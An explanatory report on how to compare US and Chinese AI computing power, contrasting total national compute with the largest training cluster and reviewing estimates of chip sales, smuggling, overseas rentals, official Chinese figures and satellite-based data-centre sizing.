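# Largest training cluster or total national compute: how to compare the United States and China in AI

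## What are the two measures, and why might they disagree?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), but they have very unequal supplies of the specialised computer chips it depends on. Analysts measure this gap in two ways. Some compare the total supply of AI chips in each country. Others compare the largest group of chips in each country that can work together to train one model. The two methods give different answers. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a web page by the research institute Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The same page puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, a ratio of roughly fourteen to one.

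### Chips and the arithmetic they do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once; Nvidia designs the leading ones. Google has its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US congressional commission's guide for lawmakers, describes the TPU as faster and more efficient because it does a narrower range of tasks. China's best-known accelerators are Huawei's Ascend chips.

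Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is given in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of strategic competition between states, treats FLOP as a stock and FLOP/s as a flow. For example, a machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, does 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, one for each second. Writers often use "compute" for the amount of work, the speed, and the hardware, so it helps to check which one a given figure describes.

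Countries own mixtures of chips of different ages and makes, and adding them up requires a common unit. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates defines it by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

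This is a fairly rough convention. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used 16-bit speeds for one table and the fastest available format elsewhere, and cautioned that the unit has no standard definition. Peak speed also leaves out memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H20, designed around US export rules for sale in China, has about one-seventh of the H100's raw speed, but on some workloads it answers users' queries about as well because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. H20s are therefore more useful for serving customers than their H100e figure suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch's conversion in its own estimate and gives a similar caution.

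### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. It begins with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text in small units called tokens and adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, so as to predict the next token better. A standard approximation, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses for its own accounts, gives the cost as

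$$C \approx 6NT$$

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *T* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers. It takes about 2*N* FLOP per token, compared with 6*N* for a training update, according to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026).

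Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, since the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and then the usual computation for a training update. If each token enters the update once, the total is 2*N* + 2*N* + 6*N*, so 40% of the arithmetic closely resembles inference. This matters for the choice of measure because inference is easy to spread across machines in different cities, which can each answer different users' questions, while pre-training is hard to spread out because its chips must exchange results continually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly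 from training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use.

### From one chip to a country

Several levels lie between a single chip and a national total. The first is the supernode, a group of chips joined by links so fast that software can treat them almost as one large chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server, with 72 GPUs, is an example. Huawei builds much larger ones, which Liao, in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, interprets as an attempt to use the connections between chips to compensate for the lower speed of each chip. The next level is the cluster, a set of AI chips on one fast network that can work together on a single training run. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and was then the largest system known to Pilz and colleagues.

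A site is one or more nearby data-centre buildings under one owner or operator. A fleet is all the chips that one company can use, at all its sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But these companies rent much of it out, and the fleet of a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic consists largely of chips owned by other companies.

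To total a country's compute, an analyst must decide what makes a chip American or Chinese. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by ownership, assigning one to China if it infers that a company based there bought it. Customs records track location instead. Suppose a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean landlord. Those chips count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use, so any national total needs to specify which basis it uses.

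### A site is not necessarily a cluster

The largest cluster is what matters for a single training run, but public evidence is mostly about sites. Satellites can photograph buildings, cooling equipment and substations, but not the network inside. Epoch AI's data-centre database therefore groups nearby buildings that share an owner or operator (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), with the caveat that they "may or may not be networked together".

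Pilz and colleagues considered four definitions of an AI supercomputer: chips in one building, chips on one campus, chips within a fixed distance, or any system that can train a large model regardless of distance. The last comes closest to what we want to know, but they rejected it because public reports almost never describe the network in enough detail to apply it. They settled on the single campus. They also kept systems whose networks might be too weak for large-scale training, reasoning that an owner can refit the network for perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the system's cost. Keeping them is reasonable for measuring what a country could soon do, but less suitable for measuring what a developer can do today.

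Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) defines a "GPU cluster" as a large collection of accelerators on one continuous campus. Only some of these are "AI supercomputers" with high-bandwidth links, so the word "cluster" in a dataset's title doesn't mean that the accelerators it lists are networked this way.

A site's capacity can also overstate the largest cluster because several tenants may share the site. Epoch often does not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. Conversely, a single site's capacity can understate the largest cluster if a company can train one model across several campuses. Google may be such a case, since it has neighbouring campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* shows that rankings of the largest campuses change with how analysts group such neighbours.

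### What each measure is good for

A country's total compute determines how much AI work of all kinds it can do in a year, including how many models its developers can train at once, how many experiments they can run beforehand, and how many people and firms can use the results. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The final training run of a flagship model is only part of the capabilities research. Models can now do some AI research, so developers can use spare chips to run them as additional researchers. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, made the economic case in a 2025 commentary, writing that a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*).

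The largest cluster determines how big a model one developer can train in a tolerable time. The duration of a run follows from its size and the machine:

$$\text{seconds} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{H100e} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run turns into useful arithmetic; Pilz and colleagues assumed 40 per cent. A developer whose cluster is too small can train for longer, but this soon stops being worthwhile because better chips and methods arrive before the run ends. The length of the longest runs had been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Pilz and colleagues calculated that this trend would produce 16-month runs by 2030, longer than the estimate they cite for the optimal duration. Chips elsewhere in the country can shorten such a run only if they can join it.

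The largest cluster limits the size of a training run, but developers have often trained well below that limit. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs required. This comparison leaves out the experiments that precede a run, so developers were probably using some of the apparent spare capacity. Even so, a country whose largest cluster is somewhat smaller than its rival's may still be able to train a model of the same size.

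### Two countries with equal totals

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have 2 million H100e, all running at 40 per cent utilisation. A has one cluster of 500,000 and thirty of 50,000, while B has forty of 50,000. A's largest cluster is therefore ten times the size of B's, even though their total compute is equal.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 2,000,000 H100e | 2,000,000 H100e |
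| Largest cluster | 500,000 H100e | 50,000 H100e |
| Time for one run of 3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 90 days | 900 days |
| Runs of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP possible in 90 days | 40 | 40 |

The countries can complete the smaller runs equally fast, since A can divide its big cluster into ten parts. A can complete the larger run ten times faster than B, which would need about two and a half years. If the developer increases model size and training text in step, then by the formula *C* ≈ 6*NT*, ten times as much compute can train a model a little over three times as large on a little over three times as much text.

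The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. A country C with a single cluster of 500,000 H100e and no other chips would match A's largest cluster but have only a quarter of A's total compute. While C used that whole cluster to train a model, it would have no chips left to serve users.

B's tenfold disadvantage depends on its clusters being unable to work together. If ten of them could join in one run without loss, B would also finish in 90 days. If joining them halved utilisation, B would take 180 days, and the gap would be only twofold. Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4.5, and Pilz and colleagues expected electricity shortages to push more developers to do the same. They suggested that a company's total capacity might then be a better measure than its largest single system. The ownership of B's forty clusters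 would also matter, because one company with forty sites could attempt this much more easily than forty companies with one each.

### How the comparison entered policy

The policy debate grew out of US export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, to slow Chinese progress in AI. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and the AI Diffusion Framework of early 2025 was meant to extend licensing to more countries, partly to reduce smuggling. Nvidia responded to the controls with weaker chips for the Chinese market, such as the H800 and the H20. The controls probably also made the gap harder to measure. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, after earlier announcements led to US sanctions. Epoch conceals the names of Chinese systems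 in its cluster dataset and rounds their figures to avoid losing its sources.

Judging whether such controls work requires a figure for the gap. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues published a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 onwards, in which the United States had 75 per cent of the combined performance and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. This figure is a hybrid of the two measures because it adds up performance across many systems but includes only large ones. To qualify, a system needed at least 1 per cent of the speed of the world's leading system, which by March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100e. The dataset also covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. Pilz and colleagues still considered the national shares fairly reliable, because a market-research estimate of China's total implied that the dataset covered about the same share of capacity in China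 as worldwide.

Others soon used the shares as national totals. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cited Epoch for a fivefold American lead in AI compute and, in the next sentence, RAND for a lead of up to tenfold in high-performance GPU clusters. Arguments about export policy also use both kinds of figure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It argues that three million of them in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, which is a claim about total compute. It adds that the chips could let China build some of the largest AI data centres in the world, which depends on how many are installed in one place.

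## How much AI compute does each country have in total?

Central estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from about 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different chips. The low figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally, from Huawei or abroad. The high figure adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The American share is over 70 per cent, whether chips are counted by location or by ownership.

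### Counting from sales and company accounts

The most detailed totals start from chip companies' sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate how many chips of each model a vendor has delivered. Epoch multiplies that number by the model's rated speed, then divides the result among owners based on vendors' comments on their customers, the customers' capital spending and press reports of large purchases. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median result.

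The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of this, a share that has fallen over time. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the total.

Epoch AI can count a chip weeks or months before anyone switches it on, because vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, as well as those from every Chinese chip designer except Huawei. ChinaTalk separately counted chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms. They add up to about 200,000 H100e, which would raise China's share by one percentage point.

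### Customs records and lists of clusters

Customs records are better suited to a count by location. Epoch AI combined them with data on domestic production to get the October 2026 figures of 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China. But World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade data, warns that customs product codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. The records also give values in dollars, so an analyst has to assume how much computing power a dollar buys, which changes with every generation of chip.

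Lists of known clusters don't need these conversions because they record actual machines, but they are incomplete. Pilz and colleagues used such a list to estimate shares of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who reused Epoch's cluster data, cautioned that the Chinese entries include only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds. If the list misses a larger share of Chinese systems than of American ones, the true US-to-China ratio among large systems was smaller than five to one.

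The 15 per cent figure for 2025 and the 10 per cent figure for 2026 are not directly comparable, because one comes from a sample of large machines and the other from trade and production data. China's share probably fell, given the trend in Epoch's ownership data, but the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Smuggled chips

A grey market supplies China with some of the Nvidia chips that US export controls forbid. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China at the median, and most of it at the top of the range.

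Epoch estimated the amount of diverted compute from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It then lowered this total to account for false or overstated claims and raised it to account for undetected cases. Its central guess was that about 25 per cent of diverted compute is detected, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

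Epoch based its estimate from the receiving end on journalists' interviews with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch then averaged the two sets of simulated results, which narrowed the range somewhat. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, which they may not be, because both estimates depend heavily on press reporting.

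Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. In the first, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, but explicitly placed only $510 million of it in China. In the second, press reports say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, and Epoch says that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. News of the Supermicro case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

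ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate is 452,000 H100e, with a range of about 190,000 to 1.3 million. It differs from Epoch's mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both are partly based on a study of 2024 smuggling by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

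Trade data offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to deceive the exporting country, which may enforce US rules, and less reason to deceive Chinese customs. At the ratio of compute to price that Epoch used for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. This estimate covers only one route, and some of the gap may have innocent causes, but it supports the view that smuggling totals hundreds of thousands of H100e rather than tens of thousands.

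### Chips rented abroad

Renting probably gives Chinese companies more compute than smuggling does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At about 2.5 H100e per B200, that one contract provides about 37,500 H100e. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have five- to seven-year reservations for much of the data-centre capacity now under construction in Southeast Asia.

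Cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationalities, so the amount of compute China rents from them is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, removing the chips that American AI developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million. Chinese companies are very unlikely to be using all of this, since it is the amount available for anyone to rent. For the lower bound, King added up reported Chinese rentals and got 670,000 H100e. King thinks the real number is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate.

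ChinaTalk estimated 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It estimated the size of known projects, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The most uncertain known project is a large cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Malaysia. The multiplier is essentially a guess, and it explains much of the difference from King's lower bound.

ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak, because the chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, and their distance from the engineers matters much less. Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to Carnegie Endowment researchers. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article suggested that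 Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

Such rentals were legal under US law in May 2026. Gavekal, an investment research firm, mentions new US restrictions on remote access, which could reduce this part of China's total if the government enforces them.

### Location, ownership and use

China's share of the 20 million H100e depends on which components of ChinaTalk's estimate are counted. The running totals and percentages below come from simply adding the estimate's medians.

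| Chips counted as Chinese | H100e added | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1,163,000 | 1,163,000 | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 1,367,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,819,000 | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,845,000 | 14% |

Legal imports and Huawei chips together come close to Epoch's ownership figure of just over 5 per cent. Everything physically in China comes to about 9 per cent, or 10 per cent with Epoch's higher estimate of smuggling. Epoch also derived 10 per cent from customs and production data, although the customs figure probably includes part of 2026. This agreement is encouraging because the two calculations use largely different evidence.

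Counting compute by who uses it, rather than by who owns it or where it is, moves rented chips from one country's total to another's but does not change the world total. American companies operate many data centres abroad, so the American share is a little higher by ownership than by location. At the end of 2025 the five largest US owners had 71 per cent and xAI had about 3 per cent, so the American share by ownership was at least 74 per cent, not counting smaller American owners.

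The American lead is therefore about seven to one by location and about thirteen to one by ownership, excluding smuggled chips. By use it is at most six to one, because the compute Chinese companies don't use totals about 17 million H100e, and some of this serves customers in other countries. Of the three, use is the most relevant to what Chinese developers can do today, but also the hardest to measure. Ownership and location are better guides to what China would keep if the United States cut off access to foreign clouds.

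All of these shares are uncertain because their components are. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e in total has a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article, ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how many chips China would need to train its models and serve their users. But it calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100e, and reached 2.8 million only by assuming that the whole fleet does useful work 20 per cent of the time. Assuming 40 per cent would have given 1.4 million, so the match between the two articles is fairly weak evidence that either is right.

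### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes much larger-sounding numbers, measured in EFLOPS (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) gives a total of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier. By the end of September the total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article about a computing conference in Hunan.

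Converting these figures to H100e requires the precision, meaning the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 is only half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in the 8-bit arithmetic behind the H100e. So the June total is

$$\frac{2{,}185 \times 10^{18}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.1 \text{ million H100e}$$

if the ministry added up 8-bit speeds, and 2.2 million if it added up 16-bit speeds. Some recent chips also offer a 4-bit format. Huawei's Ascend 950 is rated at 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic and 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> in 8-bit, so a count based on each chip's fastest format would credit it with twice its 8-bit speed.

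Xinhua's report doesn't give the numerical precision of its figure. An unsigned web page, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, labels a July 2026 total as 16-bit, but this is weak evidence. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS. That would be 0.8 million H100e if measured at 8 bits or 1.6 million at 16 bits. Chip counts from ChinaTalk and Epoch put the compute inside China at roughly 1.8 to 2 million H100e, so 16-bit seems more likely.

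Even this inference is uncertain, because it's unclear which machines the officials count. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, divides China's computing power into general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. A Chinese figure for "computing power" without the word "intelligent" may therefore include ordinary servers. A total for intelligent capacity alone could include or exclude smuggled chips, idle chips and hardware awaiting installation. Official bodies also disagree. The head of the National Institute of Data Development, quoted in Internet Info Agency (2026), gave 2.4 million PFLOPS for the end of June 2026, about 10 per cent above the ministry's number for the same date.

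Converting 2,185 EFLOPS to H100e for comparison with an American total is uncertain by a factor of about two because of numerical precision alone. The growth rates are more useful, provided each agency keeps its method constant.

### Chip production and the future totals

The United States leads by more in new chips than in installed ones. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year, equal to 880,000 H100e, and that Nvidia would ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each is about one-seventh as fast, so its output in H100e is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Using the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises the share to only 6 per cent.

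The United States has other suppliers besides Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

Huawei's main constraint is memory. Fast AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies next to the processor, which Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make in volume. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 750,000 chips that use slower memory, 430,000 that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 240,000 that use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 more that depend on smuggled HBM. Only about a sixth of these chips therefore use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects Huawei to exhaust its stockpile during the year.

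Chinese production of HBM is growing quickly, but this may not raise Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a gap of about a hundredfold, so Epoch thinks Huawei's output could remain at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's if it uses only Chinese HBM. If smuggling increased Huawei's usable memory tenfold, this would rise to about 11 per cent.

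Erich Grunewald's median forecast is that China will acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of AI compute in 2026 from all sources except rental, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. The unit is based on Nvidia's B300 chip. He compares this total with the single campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which will house over 300,000. He estimates that China's new chips could train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at the same time, if their owners could assemble them into suitable clusters.

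The mix of chips in this forecast now looks doubtful. Grunewald expected about 60 per cent of the compute to come from legal imports of Nvidia's H200 and only 25 per cent from Huawei. But according to Tom's Hardware's 2026 article *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*, Nvidia had not managed to ship the H200 or the H20 to China. His figure for Huawei, meanwhile, is roughly 200,000 H100e (at 2.5 H100e per B300), less than a quarter of Epoch's later estimate. One likely reason is that he expected the HBM shortage to limit production, whereas Epoch includes the 750,000 chips with slower memory. The two errors would roughly cancel, because with Epoch's figure for Huawei and no H200s, China would still acquire around 400,000 B300-equivalents, well within his range.

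Chip exports to China could narrow the gap in total compute faster than Huawei's production can. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if the US government banned all chip exports to China and none were smuggled. If it instead allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's B300, the US advantage would fall to less than four times. Both estimates cover only compute added in 2026, so the ratio of installed totals would change more slowly.

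China's share of AI compute would fall under its own plans if its competitors keep up their present pace. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the industry ministry's target, which requires growth of about 37 per cent a year from the 2,592 EFLOPS China had in September 2026. The market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast a slightly higher 10,524 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even on the generous assumption that the target is measured in 16-bit operations, 9,800 EFLOPS is about 9.9 million H100e, less than half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. China may well beat its target, however, as its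 official total more than doubled in the past year.

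## How large is the largest site in each country?

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI site in the United States has about 1.5 million H100e and the largest known one in China about 123,000, a ratio of twelve to one. It had chip counts from a filing to investors for most of the American site, but for the Chinese site it relied on satellite pictures of cooling equipment and a guess about which chips the equipment cools.

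### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre shows roughly how much power the machines inside can use. Epoch AI looks for three features that together set an AI data centre apart from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a substation. Its analysts count the cooling units, measure them and estimate how much heat each can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. This gives the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

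$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch's model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit document.

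The model isn't always this accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure. In practice, its results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values Epoch could find, although Epoch partly tuned the model on those values. Epoch estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause larger errors. Epoch once took the condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans, and the model does not cover them.

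Researchers can check satellite images against permits, company statements and drone pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats satellite images as a form of independent verification, and uses xAI's Colossus site in Memphis as one of its two case studies.

The next step converts power into a number of chips:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

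Here the overheads cover everything that draws power alongside the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Converting these chips to H100e gives the site's capacity.

### Guessing the chip

The weak step is deciding which chip to put into this formula, because satellite images don't show it. Owners occasionally disclose their chips. When they don't, Epoch works out what the owner was buying at the time and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. This method is fairly reliable for Google, which mostly uses its own TPUs, but much less so for a Chinese company, which might have Huawei chips, legally bought H20s, or smuggled newer Nvidia chips.

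These chips differ greatly in how much computing they do per watt. The table shows what 100 MW of IT power would support with each. The Nvidia rows scale up figures for individual sites from a copy of Epoch's data that Globaia (2026) published in September. The Ascend row uses Epoch's estimate for a site in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and a rating from Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* that puts each Ascend 910C at 76 per cent of an H100.

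| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 126,000 | 19,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 73,000 | 56,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 45,000 | 115,000 |

The choice of chip can therefore change an estimate sixfold, a much bigger effect than the usual error in the power figure.

Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, seems to be a case of this. The data behind a chart that Epoch AI published in June 2026 put the site at 130,000 H100e, which would have made it the largest in China. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, which dates from July, gives only 32,000. Epoch doesn't explain the change, but most likely it first assumed a better chip and then switched to the H20. Both versions have the site opening in the same two stages on the same dates, and the estimates for both stages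 fell about fourfold. The current version assumes H20s and 169 MW of IT power. H20s would need almost 690 MW to provide 130,000 H100e, while providing it with 169 MW would require chips somewhat more efficient than H100s.

It is still a guess that Zhangbei uses H20s. With Ascend 910Cs the same buildings would hold about 94,000 H100e, and with B300s about 195,000, which would again make it the largest known site in China. The power estimate is also uncertain because the latest satellite image is from December 2025. It showed snow in some of the fans on two buildings, a sign that those fans were not yet running.

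If Epoch is right about the H20s, Zhangbei has about 213,000 chips, slightly more than Colossus had in March 2025. These chips, equivalent to 32,000 H100s in computing power, would be a poor substitute for Colossus in training but more useful for inference than 32,000 H100s.

### The American record

The world's largest data centre was in the United States throughout the period covered by Epoch's June chart. The table shows the chart's main steps and ends with two later estimates for Colossus 2.

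| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,112,000 |
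| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The rise from 100,000 to 760,000 took 21 months, a doubling about every seven months. The November figure fits this trend almost exactly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power has doubled only every ten months, and more efficient chips account for the difference.

The estimate of 1,112,000 comes from the prospectus SpaceX filed before selling shares. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites the prospectus for a first group of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch dated the expansion to June 2026 because by then the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough electricity for about 900 MW. This is good evidence that SpaceXAI could run the extra chips by that date, but weaker evidence that it had installed all of them.

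On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle at 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which put it first on both measures. New Carlisle had 818,000 H100e and provided about a third less compute per megawatt than Colossus 2, presumably because of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Ranking sites by power, as the press often does, can therefore give a different order from ranking them by compute.

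*Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах*, a Russian news report from 2026, cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 could grow from 0.4 GW in January to 2.4 GW by the end of the year. Epoch's projection is lower, at 1.5 GW of IT power in early 2027. Much of the gap would disappear if SemiAnalysis means the power of the whole facility, because 1.5 GW of IT power needs about 2.1 GW in total at Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other losses.

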